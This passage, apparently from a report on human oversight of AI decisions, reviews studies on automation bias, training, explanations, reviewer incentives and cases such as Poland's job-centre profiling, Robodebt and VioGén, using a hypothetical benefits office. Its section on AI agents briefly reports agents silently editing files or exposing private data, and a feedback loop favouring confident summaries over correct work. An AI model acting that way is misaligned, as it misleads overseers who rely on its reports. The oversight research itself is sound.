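Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told some people which types of case an AI handled badly. They gave 225 online workers one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying birds, or classifying satellite images. A third of the workers had no AI, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers plus a warning on cases of those types, for example that the model was 20% accurate for this type of case. Each worker judged 30 cases. The AI was right about 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, two of the five in one weak group and one of the five in the other.

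Workers with the AI and the warnings did significantly better than workers without AI on the hotel reviews and the birds. They did not do significantly better overall than workers with the AI's answers alone in any of the three tasks, and the office needs this second comparison to judge whether warnings help. With at most 25 workers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

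The warnings helped with two similar species of woodpecker that the AI often confused. Workers who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than workers who had no AI, while those who also saw the warning did not. Once they knew the AI mixed up the two species, they could look at the picture and decide for themselves.

The warnings did not significantly change accuracy on the hotel reviews they described. The AI was wrong about four in five reviews with more than three exclamation marks. A review is either genuine or fake, so a worker who always reversed the AI's answer would have got 80% of those right. Cabrera and colleagues think the workers didn't know whether to override the AI. When people have no opinion of their own about a case, they don't seem to readily infer from "20% accurate" that they should choose the other answer. Similarly, a caseworker may read that the model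 is often wrong about people with several employers and still accept its flag, because nobody has said which record would show whether the flag is right.

Workers who saw warnings also seem to have relied more on the AI when no warning appeared. This helped them because the AI was 95% accurate on those cases. The same reliance could do harm at the benefits office, where the error profile is incomplete and a caseworker might take a missing warning as a sign that the flag is right.

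Some people draw the wrong lesson from their training. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) had 50 online workers answer questions about passages of text, with the option of letting an AI answer instead. The AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. The workers practised on nine questions with feedback and wrote down what they learned from each. Only 25 drew the right lessons. Some of the others drew lessons that were too general, such as that the AI was good at questions about people when it was good at questions about musicians.

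In the test that followed, the workers who had learned the right lessons scored about 63 out of 100 for answer quality, and the rest scored about 54. Those who learned the right lessons may have been more careful people, since nobody assigned them to learn those lessons. The taught group as a whole did no better than an untaught group (58.2 against 57.6), although the untaught workers had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

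In a later experiment, reported in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave people ready-made lessons. An algorithm found the kinds of cases in which earlier participants had wrongly relied on an AI or wrongly ignored it, and a language model described each kind in plain words. The lessons therefore covered people's mistakes in using the AI as well as the AI's own errors.

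Participants had to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. People working alone were right 78.5% of the time and the AI 79.0%. People who used the AI without the lessons got 77.2%, and people who had the lessons first got 82.6%. Another group, whose lessons came from a different algorithm, got 80.4%, which was not significantly better than having no lessons.

Everyone in this experiment, including the people without lessons, had first seen a card that listed the AI's accuracy in different conditions, such as 90% for pictures with more than five traffic lights and 62% for those with one to four. The experiment therefore shows that practice with specific lessons can add something to a document like a model card. It can't show what the card itself contributed, because every group saw it.

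The same method had no effect on multiple-choice exam questions. Participants were right 75.0% of the time with the AI alone and 74.4% of the time when they also had the lessons. The AI was much better than the participants at these questions, and its explanations often indicated uncertainty, so Mozannar and colleagues think participants may already have had much of the information they needed.

Knowing about a failure can also let people prevent it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a user study in which participants worked with AIs that fought simulated battles and had planted faults. One AI stopped attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood this could lure the enemy out of that corner. A benefits office that knows the model misreads incomplete payroll data can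 likewise wait for the late file before running the model.

### General courses on AI

A general course on AI is easier to organise than lessons about one model, and the EU's AI Act has made AI literacy a legal matter. But knowing how AI works in general may not help a reviewer recognise a wrong output.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage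 points.

That average includes three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites research by Qazi and colleagues as evidence that literacy training did not eliminate automation bias. The Pakistani trial supports that, but it doesn't show that the course was useless. The trial had no untrained group, and untrained doctors might have done even worse.

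Literacy scores can also rise without the relevant skill improving. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people learned about AI through a role-play based on how a language model is trained. They scored higher than a control group on AI literacy overall, and especially on data literacy, but not significantly higher on the items about recognising AI persuasion and its influence.

A short course that included practice in checking an AI's work produced more encouraging results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Some attended a two-hour workshop on how language models go wrong, where they practised evaluating answers and improving prompts. Two days later, all the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important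 information.

Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. When they accepted a poor prompt, they were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question. They accepted good prompts about as often as the other pupils did, so they don't seem to have become suspicious of everything. However, the school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Rewriting a prompt is also a very different task from checking a fraud flag.

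The pupils' ratings of their own familiarity with AI did not reliably predict their behaviour. The benefits office therefore shouldn't judge its training by asking caseworkers how confident they feel afterwards.

### Explanations of single outputs

Instead of teaching caseworkers about the model in advance, the office could show them an explanation of why the model raised each flag, such as "income from an undeclared employer in March". The flag may still be wrong, and a plausible explanation can make it more convincing.

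The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in short written cases. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' accuracy fell significantly. The EDPS also cites 2021 research by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes another randomised experiment, in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate and explanations did not fully undo the harm.

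References to sources can have a similar effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared the answers of 46 physicians with and without a language model's advice. The advice raised their overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong on their own were more likely to adopt correct advice (77% of the time rather than 34%), but those who had been right were less likely to resist wrong advice (35% rather than 92%).

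The citations were associated with greater willingness to accept both kinds of advice. But the physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the advice, so some may have viewed the citation favorably because the advice had already convinced them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong answers, but sources helped people reject the wrong ones. The difference in results may depend on whether people read the source or only notice that there is one, but that is a guess.

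More detailed displays don't necessarily help either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting AI advice. Across the experiment, participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. If overriding right advice always led to a wrong answer, they made at least 11 more errors per 100 decisions than they would have by accepting all the advice. The more detailed displays changed how often people followed the advice but didn't make them better at telling right advice from wrong.

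Explanations are more useful if they make an output easier to check. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites research showing that they reduce over-reliance when checking an output becomes easier than accepting it blindly. "Undeclared income from Hillside Farm in March" helps a caseworker check the output, because they can look for that employer on the claim form and phone the farm. A chart of how 40 factors contributed to the score would probably not help them check it.

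Another option is to show how reliable each output is likely to be. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and the advice again contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy in benchmark tests and, for each case, a rating and a coloured traffic light based on three language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

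The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The earlier experiment with heart sounds suggests that a general figure can do harm once it is out of date, so the traffic light may well account for most of the improvement. But the traffic light will show green for a wrong answer when the language models make the same mistake.

### Whether technical expertise protects people

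*Misplaced Trust* (2020) gives little reason to expect that it would be enough for the office to give the job to someone who understands machine learning. In an online experiment, people still followed wrong recommendations even when they could usually do the task unaided, could see that the system had very low confidence, and had the expertise to understand what that meant. However, they rejected wrong recommendations more often than right ones. The scenarios had no real consequences, and the researchers couldn't be sure that everyone was paying attention.

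An expert in machine learning knows how models go wrong in general, but may not know whether this claimant worked at Hillside Farm. Expertise in the subject seems to protect people better from being misled by a model. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, found that a higher level of medical training strongly protected them. The study was small and used written descriptions instead of scans, but the mammography experiment discussed earlier points in the same direction. None of these studies compared the two kinds of expert directly. If the office has to choose, on this evidence it would do better to teach experienced caseworkers about the model than to teach a data scientist about benefits.

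### Which lessons are worth teaching

The office should teach caseworkers to recognise and check a kind of claim that the model gets wrong, since warnings helped with the woodpeckers but not with the hotel reviews. The traffic-light lessons helped people who were about as accurate as the AI. Such people have the most to gain from knowing when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves.

None of the researchers measured whether the benefits lasted for months. Mozannar and colleagues tested people straight after teaching them, and Clerc and colleagues waited two days. In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, people didn't have to remember anything, because the warnings appeared on the screen beside the cases they applied to. The office can do the same by putting a short note on each flag that fits a known error, so that caseworkers don't have to remember what a trainer said months earlier.

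### A training plan for the benefits office

The plan needs about a day for teaching and another for the test:

1. **What a flag means (half an hour).** Caseworkers learn how to read a score, and that most flags at this office are wrong.
2. **The main errors (one hour).** The trainer covers three or four errors that are common or do serious harm, and shows which record to check for each. For people with several employers, caseworkers compare each employer's payroll entry with the claim form. The trainer also shows them correct flags on such people, and wrong flags that fit no known pattern.
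3. **Practice (four hours).** Caseworkers decide about 20 closed claims at ten minutes each. They write down their own answer before seeing the model's, and learn the right answer after each claim. They then write down what they have learned, and the trainer corrects any lesson that is wrong or too broad.
4. **What they may do (half an hour).** Caseworkers practise clearing a flag, asking for more time and reporting a suspected fault.

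The test uses 40 other closed claims with reliable answers, all of which the model flagged:

| Type of claim | Number | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Several employers, wrong flag | 10 | Clear the flag |
| Several employers, right flag | 10 | Let it stand |
| One employer, wrong flag | 10 | Clear the flag |
| One employer, right flag | 10 | Let it stand |

To pass, a caseworker must clear at least 15 of the 20 wrong flags and no more than 3 of the 20 right ones. This rules out the obvious shortcuts. Accepting every flag fails the first requirement, and clearing every flag fails the second. Clearing only the claims with several employers fails both, because it clears ten wrong flags and ten right ones.

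With only 40 claims, luck can affect the result. A good caseworker, who clears 80% of wrong flags and 5% of right ones in the long run, would still fail the test about one time in five. Allowing a second attempt with different claims is therefore fair, and it raises that caseworker's chance of passing to about 96%. A weaker caseworker, who clears only 60% of wrong flags, would have about a 23% chance of passing with two attempts. A longer test would distinguish between them better, but 40 claims at ten minutes each already take nearly seven hours.

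For flagged claims, the pass mark is much stricter than the break-even test requires, but it still allows many errors. The model flags 495 honest people in every 10,000 claims. A caseworker who clears 75% of these wrong flags leaves about 124 people without their payments. If the office finds that unacceptable, it needs a higher pass mark or a better model.

The office can use the same test to find out whether its training works. It can draw lots so that half the caseworkers take the test before the training and half take it afterwards. If the second group does no better, the office should change the lessons. In a small team, only a large difference would show up.

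Caseworkers should retake the test with new claims after six months and after any update that changes the model's errors. The six-month interval is arbitrary, and the office can adjust it after seeing the first results. Anyone who fails twice can keep gathering evidence on flagged claims, but a colleague who has passed should decide them.

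## Giving the reviewer time, authority and reason to disagree

A caseworker who has passed the test can recognise many of the model's errors but may still let wrong flags stand, because a supervisor counts the files they close or because clearing a flag means writing a report. Knowledge is one of four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, and an organisation can undermine the other three by the way it arranges the job.

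### Polish advisers who rarely changed a profile

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles by their supposed "employment potential". It calculated a score from 24 answers, 8 from the job centre's records and 16 from an interview with an adviser. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. About a third of people received the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes, and they had no right of appeal.

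Advisers could change the profile the program assigned. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures showing that about half of the advisers did so at least once, but that they changed only 0.58% of all profiles. If the program put at least one person in twenty in the wrong profile, the advisers corrected at most 12% of its errors.

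An adviser had to type a justification to change a profile but not to accept it, and the software displayed a notice that it recorded all such changes. In 2014 each adviser had an average of 234 unemployed clients, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail, and also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

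*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that advisers were reluctant to override the program even though they were critical of it, so a low override rate does not necessarily mean that they agreed with it. Some advisers worked around the program instead. For example, its 22 possible obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so advisers ticked something close, such as "too much competition", or made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Override statistics don't include these workarounds, so nobody learns from them that the program needs correcting. The workarounds also don't always help the unemployed person.

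In the Polish case, the effects of these pressures can't be separated from those of ignorance, because the EDPS also mentions insufficient training and unclear guidance on when to override. But the case does show pressures that laboratory experiments leave out. A radiologist in an experiment, for example, has no manager who has forbidden overrides. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same job centres, observes that earlier research on over-reliance had focused on people's cognitive limitations.

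### Robodebt and the effect of a target

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the income that welfare recipients reported with tax office data. A mismatch often led to a debt notice. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under policies and performance targets that prioritized volume over accuracy.

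The EDPS treats this as a failure of "fitting intentions", since staff in theory had the power and understanding to override. It gives no figures for how many notices they checked or how many were wrong, so we can't tell from its account how much of the harm the targets caused. Blaming intentions may also be unfair to the employees, because a target can prevent even a caseworker who wants to protect claimants from doing so.

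Suppose reading a claimant's file takes ten minutes, as in the earlier calculations, and one flag in three also needs half an hour of phone calls. A proper check then takes 20 minutes on average, so a caseworker who reviews flags for four hours a day can check 12. If a manager sets a target of 20, the caseworker can meet it by checking 10 properly and accepting the other 10 after a four-minute glance. Since about six in seven flags at this office are wrong, eight or nine honest people a day would lose their payments without a proper check.

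### Professionals who knew which AI discriminated

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested reviewers who had been told about a model's main fault. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, report an experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose which applicant to hire or lend to in 12 pairs. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done timed addition and decided how much borrowed money to repay. The professionals' pay depended on the performance of an applicant they had chosen.

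About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

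The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI did not, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The warning therefore did not stop a known fault from influencing decisions.

But the professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI's overall grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. The professionals' own preferences, such as Germans' preference for German applicants, influenced their choices about equally in all three groups. Most of them would have earned more by accepting every recommendation from the AI they had, and their pay did not reward fairness.

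The 13 volunteers interviewed after the experiment saw it as their role to represent their employer's perspective and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. The experiment is often summarised as showing that professionals put their employer's interests before fairness, but that finding comes from these interviews. The experiment itself involved no employer, so it can't show how often such loyalty changes a decision. The volunteers also asked for better guidance on when to override, which the benefits office could give in writing: "If the payroll file is late, clear the flag."

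These results complicate the lesson from Poland, because an office that makes it easier to override the AI also makes it easier for reviewers to act on their own prejudices.

### Minutes per claim

An office can work out how much time its reviewers will have before it starts using a model:

minutes per flag = reviewers × review hours per year × 60 / flags per year

If the benefits office handles 100,000 claims a year, its model raises about 5,750 flags. A caseworker who reviews flags for four hours a day, 220 days a year, has 880 hours. One caseworker would have about 9 minutes per flag, which is not quite enough to read the file, let alone phone anyone. A proper check takes 20 minutes. Two caseworkers would have about 18 minutes per flag and three would have about 28, so the office needs three.

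More time could help reviewers because people under pressure look less for evidence against the computer's answer. The EDPS cites aviation research suggesting that time pressure can worsen automation bias. But longer reviews cost more, and extra time doesn't guarantee better review, as the unhurried physicians in the heart-sound experiment showed.

If the office can't afford three reviewers, it can raise the threshold so that the model flags fewer claims. It shouldn't let flags take effect automatically after two weeks without review, because the model would then be making the decision. If payments continue until a caseworker acts, the office bears the cost of a backlog and honest claimants can still pay their rent.

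### Original evidence and judging first

Like the child-welfare hotline workers, caseworkers need to be able to open the original records, such as the claim form, payslips and payroll entries. They also need permission to phone the claimant, because they can't spot a mistake in the underlying data from a summary on the model's screen. In Poland, unemployed people couldn't see which answers the adviser had ticked for them, so they couldn't correct any mistakes.

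Wider access takes time and lets more staff see private bank records. It may also show reviewers more details that could prejudice them, as the experiment with applicants' nationalities suggests. The office can reduce that risk by not displaying details that are irrelevant to the flag.

Caseworkers could also record their own judgement before they see the model's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this for agents because it stops the person from using the system's answer as a starting point and creates a record that auditors can examine. In the heart-sound experiment, this didn't improve final answers overall, so the office shouldn't expect much from it alone.

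Caseworkers at the benefits office also review only flagged claims, so they know the model's verdict as soon as they receive a file. The office could hide the verdict by mixing in unflagged claims. Adding one for every four flagged claims would increase the workload by a quarter, and the caseworkers' suspicions about the extra claims shouldn't affect anyone's payments, since reviewing unflagged claims tends to add errors. Because this is a lot of work for an uncertain gain, a short trial seems more sensible than a permanent rule.

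### A second reviewer

Many organisations have a second person check important decisions, a practice the EDPS calls the "four-eyes principle". The two people can work one after the other, or each can judge the case without knowing the other's answer. The EDPS says a second reviewer can catch occasional mistakes and reduce the effect of one person's biases.

Whether this helps claimants depends on what happens when the reviewers disagree. Take the 575 flags that the model raises in 10,000 claims, of which 495 are wrong. Suppose that each reviewer clears 60% of the wrong flags and 3% of the right ones, and that their mistakes are independent:

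| Rule | Files read in total | Wrong flags left standing | Frauds cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 575 | 198 | 2 |
| A second reviewer checks flags that the first let stand, and may clear them | 851 | 79 | 5 |
| A second reviewer must approve every flag that the first wants to clear | 874 | 317 | 0 |

The last two rules need almost the same amount of work, but the first of them cuts the number of honest people who lose their payments by more than half, while the second raises it by more than half. Organisations that require a supervisor to approve overrides have chosen the second, perhaps without realising its effect. That rule makes sense where a wrong override is much more harmful than a wrong acceptance, but this office considers a wrong acceptance the more harmful error.

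The figures are optimistic because the reviewers' mistakes won't be independent. Both see the same flag and the same late payroll file, and the second may trust the first. If they always make the same mistakes, the second reviewer adds expense without catching any more errors.

### Written reasons for every decision

In Poland, only those who disagreed with the program had to explain their decision. The benefits office could drop the requirement, but it would lose information about the model's errors and any chance of noticing prejudiced overrides. Gaudeul and colleagues want organisations to give users a way to justify their overrides, which seems right as long as accepting the program's output takes as much effort.

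Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend that people who use AI for high-stakes decisions justify those decisions in their own words. The benefits office could require caseworkers to state, for every decision, which record they checked and what it showed. A caseworker who lets a flag stand would have to write something like "Hillside Farm's payroll shows wages in March that the claim form leaves out". The claimant could then see what to dispute.

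People can do this by rote too, and a tired caseworker may paste yesterday's answer. If writing each answer takes two minutes, 5,750 flags take about 190 hours a year. Kasneci and Kasneci offer a perspective and don't test the idea, so there is no figure for how many errors such a field prevents. The field would at least remove the Polish advisers' incentive to accept.

### Protection, authority and independence

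The EDPS notes that operators may not override a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system later proves right. If a caseworker's appraisal counts the fraudulent cases they cleared but not the wrong flags they let stand, their safest course is to accept every flag.

The office can promise to judge a reviewer's decision by the evidence available at the time, not by how the case turned out. It can also forbid managers to reverse an override without writing down their own reasons. This protection must have limits, because reviewers can be careless or prejudiced. The office should still question any override or acceptance that has no evidence behind it.

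Reviewers also need the authority to act without asking permission. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Even if its members had fully understood the algorithm, they could not have used that knowledge to help students.

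Mitchell and colleagues propose that nobody should review an output if they benefit from its approval. At the benefits office, this means the manager responsible for the savings target shouldn't also appraise the caseworkers. Caseworkers also shouldn't receive a bonus for overrides, because that would only reverse the bias.

Separating reviewers from everyone else is difficult in an office of six people, and reviewers who sit apart may lose touch with how the work is done. They also still have the same employer. The 13 volunteers were loyal to their company, and moving them to another department might not have changed that. An outside reviewer would be more independent but might know nothing about foster carers or the winter heating grant.

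### When the model is an agent

So far, the caseworker has reviewed one output per claim. Suppose the office replaces its fraud model with an AI agent that opens the claimant's records, searches the payroll data, writes to employers, drafts a letter and stops the payment. If the agent takes 40 steps per flagged claim and each needs approval, the office's three reviewers would receive 230,000 requests a year and have about 41 seconds for each.

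Checking only the final letter would take less time but could miss much of what went wrong. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about one in three 40-step runs contains an error. Mitchell and colleagues list errors that may not show in the result, such as an agent silently editing a file, making private data public or calling a tool with the wrong settings. When several agents work together, one may also fail to pass on information that another needs.

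People take shortcuts when they have a lot to review. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These assumptions save time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover a fault in the code.

Careless approvals can also affect later versions of an agent, because developers often use approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever has a confident summary, training can favour confident summaries over correct work, which would make the agent's mistakes harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential feedback loop but don't measure whether it has happened.

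One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Kasneci and Kasneci would automate low-risk actions, require a person to confirm medium-risk ones after seeing the evidence, and require independent verification of high-risk ones. The office's agent could read payroll records without approval, ask before it writes to an employer, and stop a payment only after someone has checked the case against the original records. With two approvals per claim instead of 40, each reviewer would have almost 14 minutes for each approval. But if someone wrongly classifies an action as low-risk, nobody will review it.

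### Loss of skill

Mitchell and colleagues also point to studies that link extended use of AI to reduced vigilance and a loss of skill. They are especially concerned about new staff, who may never learn a task that the agent has always done for them. A caseworker hired after the agent was introduced might never have compared a payslip with a claim form, and would struggle to notice when the agent made mistakes in doing so.

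Some of this evidence is preliminary, including an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. Brain connectivity during essay writing is weak evidence about the ability to check a benefit claim. Older work, such as Bainbridge's on plant operators, supports the general idea that unused skills decline, but how quickly this happens to caseworkers is unknown.

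The office can reduce the risk by having every caseworker investigate some claims without AI. At one day a month, this would take about 5% of their working time. It would also show the office whether anyone could still do the work if the agent broke down.

### What developers and deployers can do

Mitchell and colleagues assign measures both to the developers of agents and to the organisations that deploy them. They argue that no single measure is sufficient. The measures differ considerably in how much evidence supports them:

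| Measure | Mainly for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers record their own view first | Developers | Tested, with no overall benefit in the heart-sound experiment |
| The agent asks for approval only of important actions and groups related steps for review | Developers | A proposal based on earlier research |
| The system tracks falling review times and override rates | Developers | Research on time pressure and on doctors' alert fatigue; not shown to improve oversight of agents |
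| The system tracks whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise | Developers | A new proposal |
| The system tracks whether the agent's style changes as reviewers tire | Developers | A new proposal |
| Staff take breaks and rotate between tasks | Deployers | Research on monitoring older automated systems |
| Staff regularly work without AI | Deployers | A proposal based on research into loss of skill |
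| Reviewers don't benefit from approval | Deployers | An argument about incentives, which Robodebt supports |

Nobody has yet tested these measures together on people who supervise agents, and Mitchell and colleagues call for such research. They also acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. A supplier that adds obstacles to over-reliance could therefore lose customers to one that doesn't, so a deployer that wants these obstacles should ask for them in the contract.

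### Objections to these measures

People might adapt to agents as they did to search engines, in which case the harm to their thinking would be modest and temporary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people evaluate the results a search engine gives them, whereas with an agent they have to authorise actions while a complicated plan is under way. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. The tools do differ, but that doesn't show that people can't adapt. Many of the reports of lost attention are users' own accounts, and only studies that follow reviewers for years could show whether they adapt.

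Better tools are only part of the solution, although others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with them, since several of their own measures are tools. People still need attention and skill to use an explanation, and the explanation may itself be wrong. Better tools also wouldn't have given the Polish advisers more than 5.2 minutes.

The most ambitious objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once developers have aligned AI systems, so that they reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on future advances, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They also doubt that training on human preferences alone can align AI systems, because people prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when such answers make them less sceptical. A simpler reply, for the benefits office,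 is that an agent can sincerely try to treat claimants fairly and still be wrong about them if nobody has told it about the heating grant.

### Signs that review has become a formality

An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. That rate is worrying only if the system is wrong in more than 5% of cases. The benefits office can make this comparison because its silent run showed that most flags are wrong. A caseworker who clears only 20% of flags catches at most about 23% of the wrong ones, even if every override is correct.

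Other signs are less conclusive but easy to look for:

- Review times fall while the share of accepted flags stays the same, or difficult claims take no longer than simple ones.
- Caseworkers clear fewer flags as the day goes on, although the model is no more accurate in the afternoon.
- Nobody phones employers or asks for documents any more.
- Different claims have identical written reasons.
- Staff change the data they enter to get the result they want, as some Polish advisers did.
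- Managers reverse most overrides, or one team never makes any.

Each of these patterns could have an innocent explanation. Caseworkers get faster with experience, and a team may happen to receive easier claims. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once people aim for it. Caseworkers who know the office times their reviews can leave a file open while they do something else. Planted errors give more direct evidence of whether caseworkers are still checking.

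### When to restrict or drop the model

The EDPS argues that human oversight cannot justify using a defective system. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. The suppliers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it.

Adding a reviewer is also the wrong remedy if the harm happens before the review. The EDPS gives the example of a system that identifies people for arrest. An officer may release someone after checking the case, but by then the police have already arrested them.

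The benefits office should drop its model if it fails the silent run, if the method behind the flags is unlawful, or if caseworkers have no evidence to check a flag against. Poland's government decided to abolish its program by December 2019. The national audit office had found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, 80% of job centres wanted it changed, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court had ruled that parliament should have set out in law which data the program could use.

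If the model is useful but the office can't review its flags as carefully as it would like, the office can restrict what a flag does. A flag would only put a claim in the queue for investigation, and payments would continue unless a caseworker found enough evidence of fraud, apart from the flag, to justify stopping them. If a tired or frightened caseworker did nothing, an honest person would still be paid. The office would miss more fraud, which it considers the less serious error. Honest people in groups that the model wrongly suspects would still be investigated more often than others.

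The model would still save a lot of work. At 20 minutes a claim, the office would spend about 2.4 hours investigating flagged claims for each fraud among them, compared with about 33 hours if it picked claims at random.

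## Checking the reviewers and reporting back to the designers

After launch, the benefits office has to check whether its caseworkers are still catching the model's errors and report what it learns to the supplier, since only the supplier can change the model. Many organisations begin with the override rate because their software already counts overrides, but the rate is a poor measure of how well people review decisions.

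### The 95% figure from Spain

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man reported for violence against his partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer fills in a form about the case, and the system assigns a risk level that determines how the police protect her. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm auditing organisation Eticas, reports that officers followed the system in 95% of cases. Eticas never got access to the system's data and took the figure from a 2014 publication. The figure therefore predates both the 2019 version of the form and VioGén-2, which replaced VioGén in 2025.

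Officers could raise the level but not lower it, and Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the Spanish interior ministry's protocol for the new system, has the same rule. The 95% therefore includes officers who agreed with the level, officers who thought it too high but couldn't lower it, and officers who didn't think about it at all. Eticas cites observations that officers relied on the system more when the pandemic added to their workload, so some officers were probably in the last group, but the figure can't show how many.

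Officers also influence the level before the system calculates it, by deciding which risk factors to mark as present. Under the 2025 protocol, they can fill in the form as often as necessary for up to 72 hours before the result becomes final. An officer who gathers better information and changes an answer may correct a wrong level without overriding the system.

The one-way rule has a sensible purpose, since an underestimate can leave a woman without protection. But it means VioGén's rate isn't comparable with that of a system whose reviewers can change a result in either direction.

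### The same rate, with very different results

Even where reviewers can change any output, the override rate doesn't distinguish good overrides from bad ones. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 claims, and two reviewers each override 100 claims, so both agree with the model 90% of the time. One overrides the 100 wrong outputs and leaves no errors. The other picks 100 claims at random, which on average corrects 10 errors and spoils 90 right outputs, leaving about 180 errors.

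A manager who wants more overrides could make decisions worse. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) gathered 21 studies of tools that estimate whether offenders will reoffend. Among offenders whose risk level an assessor had overridden, the tools' original levels had an AUROC of 0.674, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. After the override, it fell to 0.593. The assessors had changed the levels often and made them less accurate overall. However, an override can look like a mistake because it changed the outcome, such as when an assessor raises someone's level and closer supervision then prevents a crime.

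People also override a model for reasons that have little to do with its errors. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, studied officers who assess defendants before trial and traced their overrides to personal, professional and organisational pressures. An office that only counts its overrides can't tell which ones corrected the model's errors.

The office needs separate estimates of the catch rate and the false override rate. It can get them by planting errors, by having someone re-examine a sample of decisions, and by following what happens to claims later. Each method has a different blind spot, so using more than one is worthwhile.

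### Planted errors

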